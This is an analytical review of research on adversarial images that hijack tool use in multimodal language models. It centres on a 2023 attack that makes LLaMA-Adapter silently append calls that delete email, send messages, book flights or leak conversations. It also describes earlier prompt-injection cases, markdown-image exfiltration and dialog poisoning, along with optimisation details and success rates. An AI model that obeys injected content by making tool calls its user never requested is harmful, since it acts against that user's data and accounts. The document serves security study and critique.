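# Visual adversarial examples that hijack tool use in multimodal language models

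## Prompt injection and adversarial images before October 2023

A multimodal language model accepts both images and text as input. During 2023, developers began connecting such models to email accounts, calendars and booking services so that chatbots could act for their users. This gave outsiders a new reason to tamper with the models' input. In October 2023, *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can do so by altering the pixels of a picture that still looks ordinary.

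In the simplest of the five attacks, a user finds a picture on social media, gives it to an assistant that has access to the user's mailbox, and asks what the picture shows. The assistant describes the picture sensibly but also deletes the user's email, which the user never asked it to do. Neither the picture nor the visible answer shows any sign of this.

### How text becomes an action

A language model only produces text, so it can't delete anything by itself. It acts through tool calls, which are text in a fixed syntax that the surrounding software detects and executes. OpenAI added a general mechanism for tool calls to its programming interface in June 2023, and the blogger Simon Willison described the sequence in *OpenAI*. The developer sends the model a description of the available functions. If the model selects one, it returns structured text that names the function. The developer's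 code then runs the function and passes the result back to the model. The Decoder gave the example of a request to send an email, which the model turns into a call with a recipient and a body.

Fu and colleagues assume that the software scans everything the model writes, executes any text that matches the tool-call syntax, and leaves that text out of the reply shown to the user. In the email attack, this text is just the name of a deletion function and one argument, inside angle brackets. If the model garbles the syntax, the software treats the text as ordinary prose, and the user sees a line of gibberish at the end of the answer. The attacker therefore needs correct syntax both to run the call and to hide it.

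The software in this set-up cannot determine whether a call reflects the user's wishes or someone else's. According to The Decoder, OpenAI warned at launch that output from an untrusted tool could lead a model to take unwanted actions, and advised developers to use trusted tools and ask users for confirmation.

### Injection by readable text

In an indirect prompt injection attack, a model working for an innocent user reads third-party content that steers what it does. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argue that the user's request and the web page to be summarised both reach the model as text, so a sentence on the page can work as an instruction.

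To test this, they built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching the web, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and keeping notes. In one demonstration, an incoming email carried instructions that made the assistant send the same instructions to the user's contacts, like a computer worm. In another, the assistant saved part of the attack in its notes and was compromised again when it read them in a new session. They also attacked a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, by putting instructions in a web page's HTML comments, which the chatbot in the browser's sidebar read even though visitors don't see them.

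These were demonstrations without measured success rates, and the mock tools returned prepared content. Some of the attacks were also fragile, such as injections aimed at a code-completion tool, which lost much of their effect inside larger programs. Still, they show that text written by a stranger can influence how a model uses a user's tools.

In April 2023, the software engineer Roman Samoilenko showed in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* that an attacker could steal a user's messages through the images ChatGPT displayed. The web version of ChatGPT displayed images written in markdown, a simple markup language in which a line of text with a web address can produce a picture. The browser requests the picture from the server at that address, and the address can contain a message. Writing an image link therefore worked like a tool call, although nobody had intended it to.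 In Samoilenko's attack, a malicious website adds instructions to whatever a visitor copies from it, and the visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT without looking closely. The instructions tell ChatGPT to end its answers with a transparent one-pixel image whose address contains the user's latest message, which the attacker then reads in the server's log.

Samoilenko reported that ChatGPT's randomness made the prompts fail from time to time, and that it was easy to get the user's earlier prompts or code into the address but very difficult to get passwords and keys. SecurityWeek reported that another researcher, Johann Rehberger, had independently found the same leak that spring. According to Willison (2023), OpenAI began to mitigate it only in December 2023. The general problem has persisted. In May, The Hacker News (2026) reported that ChatGPT's web interface was automatically fetching markdown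 images whose addresses came from a page it had just summarised.

Fu and colleagues treated the markdown leak as the most difficult of their five targets. They criticize the text attacks as not stealthy, because a careful user can find the foreign instructions in the prompt history. That's true, but few people inspect what their assistant has read, and the HTML comments in the Bing Chat attack were already invisible on the page. A stronger criticism is that a person or a filter can find readable instructions, while an image can influence the model in a form that nobody can read.

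### Gradients, pixels and words

An adversarial image is one whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a model produce an output the attacker chose. The idea is about a decade older than multimodal chatbots, and researchers first studied it on classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation of why such images fool classifiers and a fast method for making them.

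To make an adversarial image for a language model, the attacker picks a target text and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gives that text a low probability. The gradient of the loss lists, for every colour value in the image, the rate at which the loss would change if that value increased slightly. Computing the gradient takes a single backward pass through the network, which requires white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights. The attacker changes every value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The total change to the original image is called the perturbation, written δ.

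Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation for why changes too small to see can fool a model, starting with a model that is just a weighted sum of its inputs. If each of n inputs moves by a small amount ε in the direction its weight points, the sum moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift can therefore be large when n is large, even if ε is tiny. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and every value moves by 1/255, the smallest step in a standard image file, the sum shifts by about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.015. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same method to work, and their one-step attacks fooled a wide variety of networks.

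An attacker can change a colour value in an image from 120 to 121 and shift the model's output slightly, but can't change text in such small steps. Text reaches the model as tokens (words or pieces of words), so the attacker has to replace one whole token with another, and the gradient at the old token is a poor guide to how the new one will affect the output.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, gave two existing text-optimisation methods up to 30 tokens to make Vicuna, a chatbot with safety tuning, write toxic words. The best success rate was 8%. The methods also failed on test cases where the researchers had made sure that a working input existed, so the low rate reflects a weak search and is little evidence that the model is robust. Attacks using images succeeded easily. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial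 Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, optimised an image and a text prompt for the same objective, with 5,000 iterations each, and the text search took roughly 12 times the computation. They calculated that an image in one of their models, which takes up the space of 32 tokens, has about 10^362507 possible settings, compared with 10^128 for 32 text tokens from a vocabulary of ten thousand.

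The advantage was not absolute. Soon afterwards Andy Zou and colleagues found optimised text strings that broke the safety training of several chatbots.

All of this work concerned jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce content that its safety training makes it refuse. Qi and colleagues optimised an image on 66 derogatory sentences, and with that image in the prompt the model complied with a wide range of harmful requests. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, who supplies the image, wants the forbidden output and doesn't need to conceal the attack. Carlini and colleagues distinguish this malicious user from a malicious third party, who plants data where an honest person's assistant will read it. The mailbox attack is of the third-party kind and needs a different defence. Deleting email is a normal task for an email assistant, and it is harmful here because this particular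 user didn't want it. As Fu and colleagues point out, safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful content therefore gives it no reason to refuse.

### Images that plant instructions

In July 2023, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues used an adversarial image against an innocent user in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. They first added the instruction to the image as visible text, but the two open models they tested, LLaVA and PandaGPT, did not follow it. They then looked for an image whose internal representation matched that of the written instruction. This also failed, because models of this kind represent images and text too differently for the two to match.

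The attack that worked, called dialog poisoning, optimised the image to force the model's first reply. A chatbot processes the earlier conversation before each new answer, so if its first reply promises to follow an instruction, later replies tend to follow it. The attack made LLaVA talk like a pirate and bring up cows while it still discussed the picture correctly. The paper acknowledges that the attack is not stealthy, since the user sees the promise. It also sets no limit on how much the pixels could change, and it gives only a handful of sample conversations, with no success rates.

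Fu and colleagues also claim that attacks of this style work only for the specific prompt the attacker optimised on. In other words, the attacks lack prompt transfer, where the same image works with user questions it was not optimised on. (Fu and colleagues did not test model transfer, where the same image works on a different model.) The claim is right that the July paper doesn't demonstrate prompt transfer, but the paper's experiments don't rule it out either, because every image conversation opens with the same request to describe the image. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also write that an attacker who doesn't know the user's question can approximate it with known queries from a plausible set, which is close to what Fu and colleagues went on to do. Only the first question was fixed, and the user's later questions could vary once the promise was in the conversation. Bailey, Ong and colleagues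 (2023) put the criticism more fairly in a later version of *Image Hijacks*, where they write that earlier attacks of this type "do not clearly demonstrate context transfer".

### Image Hijacks and the claimed gap

*Image Hijacks* appeared in September 2023, and prompt transfer is built into its method. Bailey and colleagues describe the behaviour they want as a rule that assigns an output to every possible user message. They then optimise one image so that the model's output follows the rule across a large collection of messages. For the two attacks aimed at an innocent user, the collection was Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions, and they tested on 1,000 instructions that the optimisation had never used. The target was a version of LLaVA built on a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model, with white-box access. (Model transfer and defences they took up in a later version.)

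In one attack by Bailey and colleagues, called leak-context, the image makes the model write a call to an email function that would send the user's message to the attacker. They did not connect a mail program and scored only the model's text. An output counted as a success only if all of it fit the template, so a slightly wrong function name was a failure.

They ran the attack under a range of limits on how much each colour value could change. A limit of 8/255 allows a change of at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255.

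| Pixel budget | Leak-context success |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% |
| 4/255 | 80% |
| 8/255 | 73% |
| 16/255 | 90% |
| 32/255 | 96% |

The larger budget can't have caused the dip at 8/255, since every image allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. The dip shows how much the result of a single optimisation run depends on chance, so a difference of several points between two rows is weak evidence. The attack was weaker when the attacker controlled only part of the picture. A 100×100-pixel patch in a fixed place on a screenshot still reached 92%, but a patch that could appear anywhere never exceeded 36%, even at 200×200 pixels.

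The September 2023 version already included these figures, which showed that images could produce tool calls. The 2024 conference version added a comparison with text, in which optimised text scored 0% on the leak-context attack.

Fu and colleagues say their attack is the first to be both stealthy and security-relevant, by which they mean that it affects the user's own data or accounts. They add that it generalises to prompts the attacker has not seen. *Image Hijacks*, which they do not cite, had already done much of this. In it, Bailey and colleagues used small pixel changes to make a model write an email call that would leak private text, and the attack worked across unseen prompts. They also got the model to copy the user's message into the call. Fu and colleagues describe copying and encoding the conversation as extremely difficult for a model, though their task also requires the model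 to rewrite the text in the encoding that web addresses use. The two papers came out about a month apart, which may explain the omission.

The attack by Fu and colleagues is still new in that it aims to preserve the model's answer to the user. In the leak-context attack, the model outputs only the email call. Someone who asks for help booking a trip to France gets no help and, if the software hides the call, presumably sees an empty reply, which a user is likely to notice. Fu and colleagues instead target the model's normal answer followed by the tool call, and their loss function scores both parts. The image therefore has to leave the model's ordinary behaviour mostly unchanged, whatever the question, and still add one exact string of code-like text at the end.

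## How the 2023 attack makes an image trigger a tool call

Fu and colleagues assume that the user wants an ordinary answer and that nobody has tampered with the model. The attacker is a stranger who wants access to the user's accounts, for instance to delete data or run up a hotel bill, but can act only through an image. The attacker might post the image on social media with an invitation to have a chatbot describe it, or place it on a web page that an assistant reads while browsing.

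The attacker also has white-box access to the model. Fu and colleagues consider this reasonable because anyone can download the weights of models such as LLaMA. The attacker can prepare the image on a private copy of the model without contacting the victim's assistant. Because the assistant runs on the same weights, the attack doesn't need to transfer to a different model. The attacker must still know the syntax of a tool that the user has connected.

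The attacker can't see or choose the question a user asks about a posted image, so the attack needs prompt transfer. It also has to go unnoticed, because the image won't spread for long once people spot the attack. A practical obstacle is that social networks usually resize and compress pictures, which alters the pixel values the attacker tuned. Fu and colleagues report no test of whether their images still work after this.

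### Five tool calls

Fu and colleagues chose five tool calls and ranked them by how hard they expected each to be.

| Target | Effect if the software runs the call | What the model has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Delete email | Empties the user's mailbox | A function name and one short argument |
| Send email | Sends a Christmas greeting to the attacker | A function name, a short sentence and an address |
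| Send email with a link | Sends an offer of free shop membership to a student mailing list | The same, with a longer message and a shortened web address |
| Book a flight | Requests a ticket from San Diego to Seattle | A JSON request with five fields |
| Leak the conversation | Sends the user's words to the attacker's server | A markdown image link with those words in the address |

The three email calls use the syntax of Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's toolkit for connecting models to other software. They differ mainly in how much text they contain that doesn't resemble natural language. A shortened web address, for example, ends in random characters that the model is unlikely to predict. The flight request copies the JSON format that ChatGPT used for the travel company Expedia. JSON puts data into named fields with quotation marks and brackets, and one missing bracket can make the whole request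 unreadable. The fifth target is the markdown leak that Samoilenko had demonstrated with readable text.

The first four targets are fixed strings, so the image only has to make one sequence of characters likely, whatever the user asks. The fifth changes with every conversation, so the same image has to make the model find the user's words, copy them exactly and encode them for a web address, where a space becomes %20 and a question mark becomes %3F. *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024), by much of the same team, gave this reason again when it called a leak that depends on the conversation strictly harder than a fixed call. The 2023 experiments kept the task fairly small, since the text to copy was a single question and not a long chat.

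### Building the loss

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per token. The sum is 0 when the text has a probability of 1 and grows as the text becomes less likely.

Let c be the user's question, x the original picture and δ the perturbation, so that the model receives the picture x+δ. Let y be the model's normal answer to c when it sees the unaltered picture, and y_adv the attacker's tool call. P(A | B) is the probability that the model writes A when it has B in front of it. The attacker wants the model to write y and then y_adv, and wants δ to be small. Fu and colleagues start with a loss that says just this:

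−log P(y, y_adv | c, x+δ) + λ_i‖δ‖

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared values), computed separately for each colour channel. The number λ_i sets how heavily that length counts.

They then object that this loss is too strict about the answer. Users accept many different wordings of a reasonable reply, but a malformed tool call fails and shows up on the screen. So they split the text into two parts with separate weights:

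−log P(y_adv | c, y, x+δ) − λ_r log P(y | c, x+δ) + λ_i‖δ‖

The attacker averages the two probability terms over many pairs of questions and answers and searches for the single δ that minimizes the total, without changing the model's weights.

The term with y_adv produces the call. It is conditioned on y because the call comes after the answer. An unattacked model would normally end its reply there, so the perturbation first has to make the opening of the call more likely than stopping, then do the same for every later token of the call.

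The term with y protects response utility. It is low when the model, given the altered image, still assigns high probability to the clean answer y. The term probably also helps trigger the tool call. During optimisation, the attacker computes the probability of the call after y, but in real use the call has to follow whatever the model has just written. The closer that text is to y, the closer the conditions are to those used in optimisation.

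The term with ‖δ‖ keeps the picture close to the original. *Imprompter* later dropped this term and the one for the answer, and limited pixel values only to the range that an image file allows. Its loss therefore does not preserve the look of the picture or the visible reply.

### The weight on the answer

Fu and colleagues introduce λ_r in order to reduce the influence of the normal answer, yet they set it to 1 in their main runs. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of writing y and then y_adv is the chance of writing y times the chance of writing y_adv after it:

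P(y, y_adv | c, x+δ) = P(y | c, x+δ) · P(y_adv | c, y, x+δ)

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum, which is the split loss with λ_r = 1. As the paper describes them, the main runs therefore used the original, unweighted loss, so splitting it had no effect.

A λ_r of 1 could have favoured the call, as Fu and colleagues intended, if their code averaged the loss of each part over its own tokens. The formulas add up the contributions of all tokens, but software often averages them. PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, does so by default for this kind of loss, according to its documentation. Suppose the answer has 100 tokens and the call has 20. With averaging, each token of the answer has a weight of 1/100 and each token of the call has a weight of 1/20, five times as much. The paper doesn't specify whether the code added or averaged, which anyone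 reproducing the attack needs to know because the same λ_r gives a different trade-off in each case.

### A penalty is not a limit

Fu and colleagues call their penalty on ‖δ‖ "technically equivalent" to projected gradient descent, the standard method for making adversarial images, but the two are not equivalent in general. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of projected gradient descent in which the attacker fixes a set of allowed perturbations in advance. If a step takes the image outside that set, the method moves it back. The finished image can't exceed the limit, even if exceeding it would make the attack more effective.

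The penalty discourages changes to the image but sets no limit on their size. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1 and every value in one channel moves by 8/255. The length of that channel's perturbation is then about 7, and with λ_i = 0.02, the value in the main runs, it adds about 0.14 to the loss. Making the tool call 15% more likely lowers the loss by the same amount, so a larger change can still reduce the total loss if it makes the tool call likely enough. The penalty also limits individual pixels very weakly, since moving a single colour value from 0 to 1 adds at most 0.02.

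For convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a bowl, there is normally some penalty weight that gives the same solution as a given limit. But a neural network's loss is not convex in the pixels. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small non-convex example in which no weight works, because the best point within the limit lies in the middle of an interval and the penalised version always ends up at one end or the other.

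Even where a suitable weight exists, an attacker has to find it by trial and error. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, examined an older attack that also uses a weight to balance two terms. On pictures of handwritten digits, the best weight ranged from 2^−11 to 2^5, a factor of about 65,000. Fu and colleagues used one value of λ_i for all their main runs, after a small search on a task similar to the simple email. Because the weight does not fix how much the picture changes, they had to measure the change after each run (SSIM was around 0.9).

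### Training one image on many questions

To make the attack transfer across prompts, the attacker optimises a single perturbation on many questions at once. This favours changes to the image that work with almost any wording, because they lower the loss on all the questions rather than just a few. Bailey and colleagues had used the same principle in *Image Hijacks*, with general instructions from Alpaca.

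Fu and colleagues combined two kinds of question. They asked GPT-4 for 100 image-related questions general enough to suit any picture. They also took the first 3,200 instructions in Alpaca and removed those that came with extra input text or were too long, which left 1,803. These instructions are unrelated to the picture and cover cases where a user uploads an image and then moves on to something else.

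For every question, the attack used the model's own reply to the unaltered picture as y, so the attacker didn't have to write any answers by hand. Because the model already assigns high probability to its own replies, the answer term starts out fairly low, and most of the optimization goes into adding the call.

The 2023 paper gives the mix of questions as 85:15 but doesn't make the order clear. *Imprompter* used the same split and specifies 85% image questions. Each optimisation step used one question, so at that ratio about 10,200 of the 12,000 steps used image questions and 1,800 used general ones. On average, each image question came up about a hundred times and each Alpaca instruction only once, so the attack was optimised mostly on questions that people are likely to ask about a picture.

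### The model and the cost

The attack targeted LLaMA-Adapter (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2023), which adds 1.2 million trainable parameters to a frozen LLaMA model with 7 billion. An image encoder summarises the picture, and a small network converts the summary into a vector of the kind that LLaMA uses for words. The model adds this vector to a set of learned prompts in its upper layers. Each of these operations has a gradient, so the attacker can calculate how a small change to any pixel would affect the probability of a tool call.

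Zhang and colleagues trained the model on image captions, Alpaca's instructions and instructions about pictures. They describe no training on tool calls, although their threat model assumes a model that has learned to use tools. This apparent lack of tool training probably made the attack harder in one respect, because the image had to elicit syntax that the model was otherwise unlikely to write. It may also have made the attack easier, because a model trained on tools can learn when a call is inappropriate.

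The images were 224 by 224 pixels. A full run of 12,000 steps took 8 to 10 hours on one A5000, a workstation graphics card. Fu and colleagues ran each attack three times with different random seeds and kept the best image, so each final image took 24 to 30 hours of computing. A single person could easily manage this, and the attacker only has to do it once to make an image that any number of people may then open.

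### When only the user's intention makes a call wrong

Deleting the mailbox is wrong only because the user didn't ask for it, so Fu and colleagues argue that their attack violates no safety alignment. In training from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. This mostly teaches values that apply to everyone. Fu and colleagues point out that the developer typically doesn't know in detail what a particular user will want.

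This argument doesn't hold equally well for all five targets. An unsolicited offer of free membership, sent to a list of students with a disguised link, looks like a scam, and a model with ordinary safety training would have some reason to refuse to send it. The experiments also couldn't test the argument, because it concerns what safety training covers, and Zhang and colleagues describe no such training for LLaMA-Adapter. Still, the argument is convincing for the deletion, the greeting and the flight.

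*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) develops a similar idea using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy associated with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the conditions under which it moves. The fifth attack sends the user's words to a stranger without the user's consent. Sending the same words to a friend at the user's request would be acceptable.

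A model can therefore have good general values and still act against the person it is working for. But a developer could train it to follow a general rule: "Make only the tool calls that the user's request supports." The developer can't know in advance what a user will want, but the assistant has the user's request, and a request to describe a picture doesn't justify deleting email.

The rule may not withstand an optimised image. An attacker with the model's weights can compute gradients through the trained rule too, and Qi and colleagues had already overcome a model's safety training with an image whose colour values changed by no more than 16/255. Fu and colleagues recommend strict authorisation for access to tools, which the surrounding software can enforce without relying on the model's judgement.

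## What the 2023 experiments found

Fu and colleagues optimised fifteen adversarial images, one for each combination of their five tool calls and three base pictures: the LLaMA-Adapter project's logo (image 1), a picture from the image generator Stable Diffusion (image 2) and a stock photo (image 3). For each combination, they did three training runs that differed only in random seed and kept the best result.

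They then tested the images on questions not used in the optimisation. A volunteer wrote 50 questions about images, with instructions to make them similar to the training questions. Another 64 questions, unrelated to the images, came from an unused part of Alpaca. The model answered each question once, so one answer changes a score by 2 points on the related questions and about 1.6 on the unrelated ones.

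### Which tool calls worked

The results distinguish a syntax match, where the model writes a call that the software would accept, from an exact match, where every argument is also as the attacker intended. If the model writes the email with the link but gets one letter of the web address wrong, the call is only a syntax match, because the software would send the email but the link would lead to the wrong place. If the model misspells the function's name, the call is neither kind of match, and the user sees the failed call on the screen.

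The ranges below cover the three images.

| Target | Syntax match, related questions | Exact match, related questions | Exact match, unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete email | 90–98% | 90–98% | 55–78% |
| Send email | 92–100% | 92–100% | 58–69% |
| Send email with a link | 86–100% | 0–100% | 0–56% |
| Book a flight | 0–46% | 0–44% | 0–9% |
| Leak the conversation | 0–34% | 0–10% | 0–8% |

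The attacks that deleted email or sent a greeting worked on nearly every question about the picture. For the attack that sent an email with a link, success depended heavily on the base picture. Image 1 produced the exact call every time, while image 3 produced an acceptable call on 86% of related questions, but never with the correct arguments. A user who opened image 3 would probably still have sent an unwanted email that differed from the attacker's.

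Fu and colleagues write in their abstract that the images make the model call tools with correct syntax "almost always (~98%)". They don't explain how they got this number, but it matches the median syntax match on related questions for the nine images that target the three email calls. Over all fifteen images, the average syntax match is 66% on related questions and 41% on unrelated ones, and the average exact match is 54% and 35%.

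The abstract also says an attacker could delete calendar events, book hotels and leak private conversations. The experiments included no calendar or hotel calls, and the leak mostly failed while the image stayed inconspicuous. Exact match is a harsh standard for a leak, because an attacker could still read a stolen question with one wrong character. Images 1 and 3 produced an acceptable link on about a third of related questions, and some of those links may have carried most of the user's words, but the paper doesn't measure partial copying. In *Imprompter*, Fu and colleagues later scored the share of words extracted correctly, and their images leaked conversation content but had more visible changes.

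Fu and colleagues argue that low success rates are acceptable for the two hardest targets, because a stealthy image will eventually reach enough victims. That argument holds only if the failures are stealthy too. An image that succeeds one time in ten and prints a broken command the other nine times would soon attract attention. They don't report how many failures displayed such text and how many produced an ordinary answer.

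### Prompt transfer

All of these scores come from new questions, so they show some prompt transfer. But the volunteer had imitated the training questions, and the unrelated questions came from the same dataset as those used in training. For a harder test, Fu and colleagues had Google's chatbot Bard describe each picture and asked GPT-4 to write 50 questions from the description. GPT-4 also wrote 50 general questions. They ran this test only for the three email calls, which had mostly worked in the first test.

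With image 1, the model's output exactly matched the deletion call on 98% of the related questions and 66% of the unrelated ones. Averaged over the nine images, exact matches fell from 82% to 77% on related questions and from 54% to 50% on unrelated ones. Fu and colleagues conclude that the images transfer "almost equally well", which is true on average but not for image 2. On related questions, image 2's score fell from 90% to 62% for deletion and from 92% to 66% for the greeting, but rose from 68% to 80% for the email with the link. The scores for images 1 and 3 stayed within 4 points of their earlier values.

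Fu and colleagues don't say whether they used the first set of questions to choose the best of three training runs. If they did, the scores on that set are slightly too high. The second test avoids this problem because it reused images they had already chosen.

In both tests, the attack was clearly weaker when the question was unrelated to the picture. A user who uploads the picture and asks for a recipe is still at risk, but less so than one who asks what the picture shows.

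### How visible the changes to the picture are

Fu and colleagues measured the change to each picture with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images by brightness, contrast and local structure and equals 1 when they are identical. The fifteen images scored between 0.87 and 0.94. Fu and colleagues say people typically can't distinguish two images that score 0.9 or above, but they cite no study for this and didn't test it on people. Four of the fifteen images also fall below that threshold.

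An older experiment suggests that the threshold is too low. In *Image Quality Assessment Using the SSIM and the Just Noticeable Difference Paradigm*, Flynn, Ward and colleagues (2013) showed 30 people side-by-side pairs of greyscale pictures and asked whether the two were identical. One picture in each pair was either the unchanged original or a JPEG-compressed copy. On average, SSIM had to reach about 0.95 before half of the viewers stopped seeing a difference. At 0.90, only 4% to 43% called the two pictures identical, depending on the picture.

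A user still might not notice the attack. Flynn and colleagues told people to look for differences and gave them the original for comparison, which someone scrolling through social media doesn't have. Compression also produces visible blocks, while an adversarial perturbation looks more like noise. The adversarial images could well pass as ordinary pictures, but an SSIM of 0.9 doesn't prove that the change is invisible. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, likewise treats SSIM as a measure of distortion, not as proof that people can't see it.

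For the two hardest targets, Fu and colleagues also tried giving up some of this similarity. They removed the penalty on the perturbation (λ_i = 0) and raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each optimisation step. These are the results for image 1 on related questions:

| Target | λ_i | Learning rate | SSIM | Syntax match | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a flight | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 22% | 20% |
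| Book a flight | 0 | 0.01 | 0.83 | 4% | 4% |
| Book a flight | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 76% | 76% |
| Book a flight | 0 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 98% | 98% |
| Leak the conversation | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 34% | 2% |
| Leak the conversation | 0 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 48% | 16% |
| Leak the conversation | 0 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 94% | 30% |
| Leak the conversation | 0 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 100% | 20% |

The flight-booking attack went from rarely working to almost always working, but the picture was obviously distorted. Removing the penalty alone lowered the success rate from 20% to 4%, and the rate rose only with larger steps. Fu and colleagues report no flight run that combines larger steps with the penalty, so it is unclear whether the attack needs a visibly distorted picture or whether the original steps were too small.

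With the most distorted image, the leak was limited by a different problem, copying the question. The model wrote an acceptable link every time but copied the question exactly only 20% of the time.

### How natural the answer stays

Fu and colleagues also tested whether the visible answer still looked normal. For each of 214 questions (50 related questions for each of the three pictures, plus the 64 unrelated ones), they collected one answer with the attack and one without it. Three computer science graduate students judged whether each answer was reasonable and natural, given the question and the original picture, and the majority decided.

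| Measure | Related, no attack | Related, attack | Unrelated, no attack | Unrelated, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | 48% | 37% | 86% | 77% |
| GPT-4 picks the answer as the odd one out | 23% | 83% | 24% | 69% |
| Loss (lower is more natural) | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Fu and colleagues describe the fall in approval as around 10% and conclude that the attack keeps answers "fairly indistinguishable" from clean ones. In relative terms, though, the number of acceptable answers about pictures fell by almost a quarter. Even without the attack, raters rejected more than half of the model's answers about pictures, so one more strange answer would hardly surprise a user. The same damage might be more noticeable in a better model.

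The human ratings are also imprecise. Agreement between pairs of raters, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.2 to 0.4, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The samples are small as well. Treating the two groups of answers as independent gives a 95% interval for the drop of roughly 0 to 22 points on related questions and −4 to 22 points on unrelated ones. The true effect could be negligible or twice as large as measured.

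GPT-4 instead received four answers to the same question, three generated from the unaltered picture and one from the attacked picture, and had to pick the one that differed most. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, but GPT-4 was right 83% of the time on related questions and 69% on unrelated ones.

Fu and colleagues put little weight on this result because GPT-4's choices barely predicted the human ratings. They compared their automated metrics by AUC, the percentage chance that a metric ranks a randomly chosen approved answer above a randomly chosen rejected one. Random guessing scores 50. GPT-4's choices scored 50 on related questions and 59 on unrelated ones. The best metric they tried was the loss, which measures how unlikely the answer is under the model, given the original picture. It scored 72 and 77, so they used it to judge answers in all the larger tests.

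That is a good reason to prefer the loss as a measure of quality, but GPT-4 was asked to tell the answers apart, and it usually could. Fu and colleagues say that a stealthy attack should leave conversations indistinguishable from clean ones, and by that standard this result counts against their attack. But the task was easier than it sounds, because the clean answers to a question shared most of their wording, so even a harmless rephrasing could make an answer stand out. A user also sees only one answer, without three clean ones to compare it with.

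The attack did less damage to the answer when it worked. Among answers where the model wrote a call with correct syntax, human approval fell only from 48% to 45% on related questions and from 90% to 83% on unrelated ones. If the rated sample had the same syntax-match rate as the full test on related questions (66%), raters approved only about 21% of the related answers where the call failed. This is probably because the software removes a correct call from the answer but leaves a broken one in it. The flight results fit this explanation. On related questions, the inconspicuous version of image 1, which rarely produced a valid call, had a loss of 1.51, while the heavily distorted version, which nearly always produced one, had a loss of 1.12.

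The abstract's claim that the attacks "do not noticeably affect the conversation" is reasonable when the tool call succeeds and the user sees only one answer, but it is too strong for the attack as a whole. The raters judged single answers, and nobody asked them whether anything looked suspicious, so the study can't show what a user would notice over a longer conversation.

### What the answer term contributes

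Fu and colleagues also varied λ_r, the weight on the model's normal answer in the loss function, using image 1 and two of the targets.

| Target | λ_r | Exact match, related | Exact match, unrelated | Loss, related | Loss, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete email | 1 | 98% | 78% | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| Delete email | 0.1 | 98% | 89% | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| Delete email | 0 | 98% | 89% | 1.37 | 1.73 |
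| Send email with a link | 1 | 100% | 56% | 1.14 | 0.86 |
| Send email with a link | 0.1 | 94% | 67% | 1.27 | 1.81 |
| Send email with a link | 0 | 86% | 36% | 1.67 | 3.82 |

The term clearly protects the answer, especially when the question is unrelated to the picture. Fu and colleagues found that in runs with a lower weight, the model kept bringing the picture into replies to general questions. A user who asked for a recipe would probably notice if the reply also discussed a llama in the picture.

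Lowering the weight to 0.1 raised success on unrelated questions by 11 points for both targets, so an attacker can get more calls by accepting less natural answers. Removing the term entirely made the email with the link less reliable, which fits the idea that the term also helps trigger the call. The deletion call did not become less reliable, perhaps because it is so short.

### Limits of the experiments

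Differences of this size are hard to interpret because the training runs varied so much. Fu and colleagues report that changing only the random seed could turn an almost perfect attack into a complete failure. They published the best of three runs, reasoning that an attacker would also keep the best image. That is a fair way to measure the threat, but it hides how often the method fails. If half of all runs failed, the best of three would still succeed seven times out of eight. Without the individual runs, readers also can't tell whether the drop from 20% to 4% for the flight came from removing the penalty or from bad luck.

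The experiments tested only one model, LLaMA-Adapter, and the attack requires white-box access to it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the attack doesn't apply to closed models. They left testing transfer between models to future work, but mentioned that other researchers had transferred jailbreaks to closed models. Transfer between prompts doesn't guarantee transfer between models, since Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) later found in *MIP against Agent* that images that worked on unseen user prompts failed on an unseen model.

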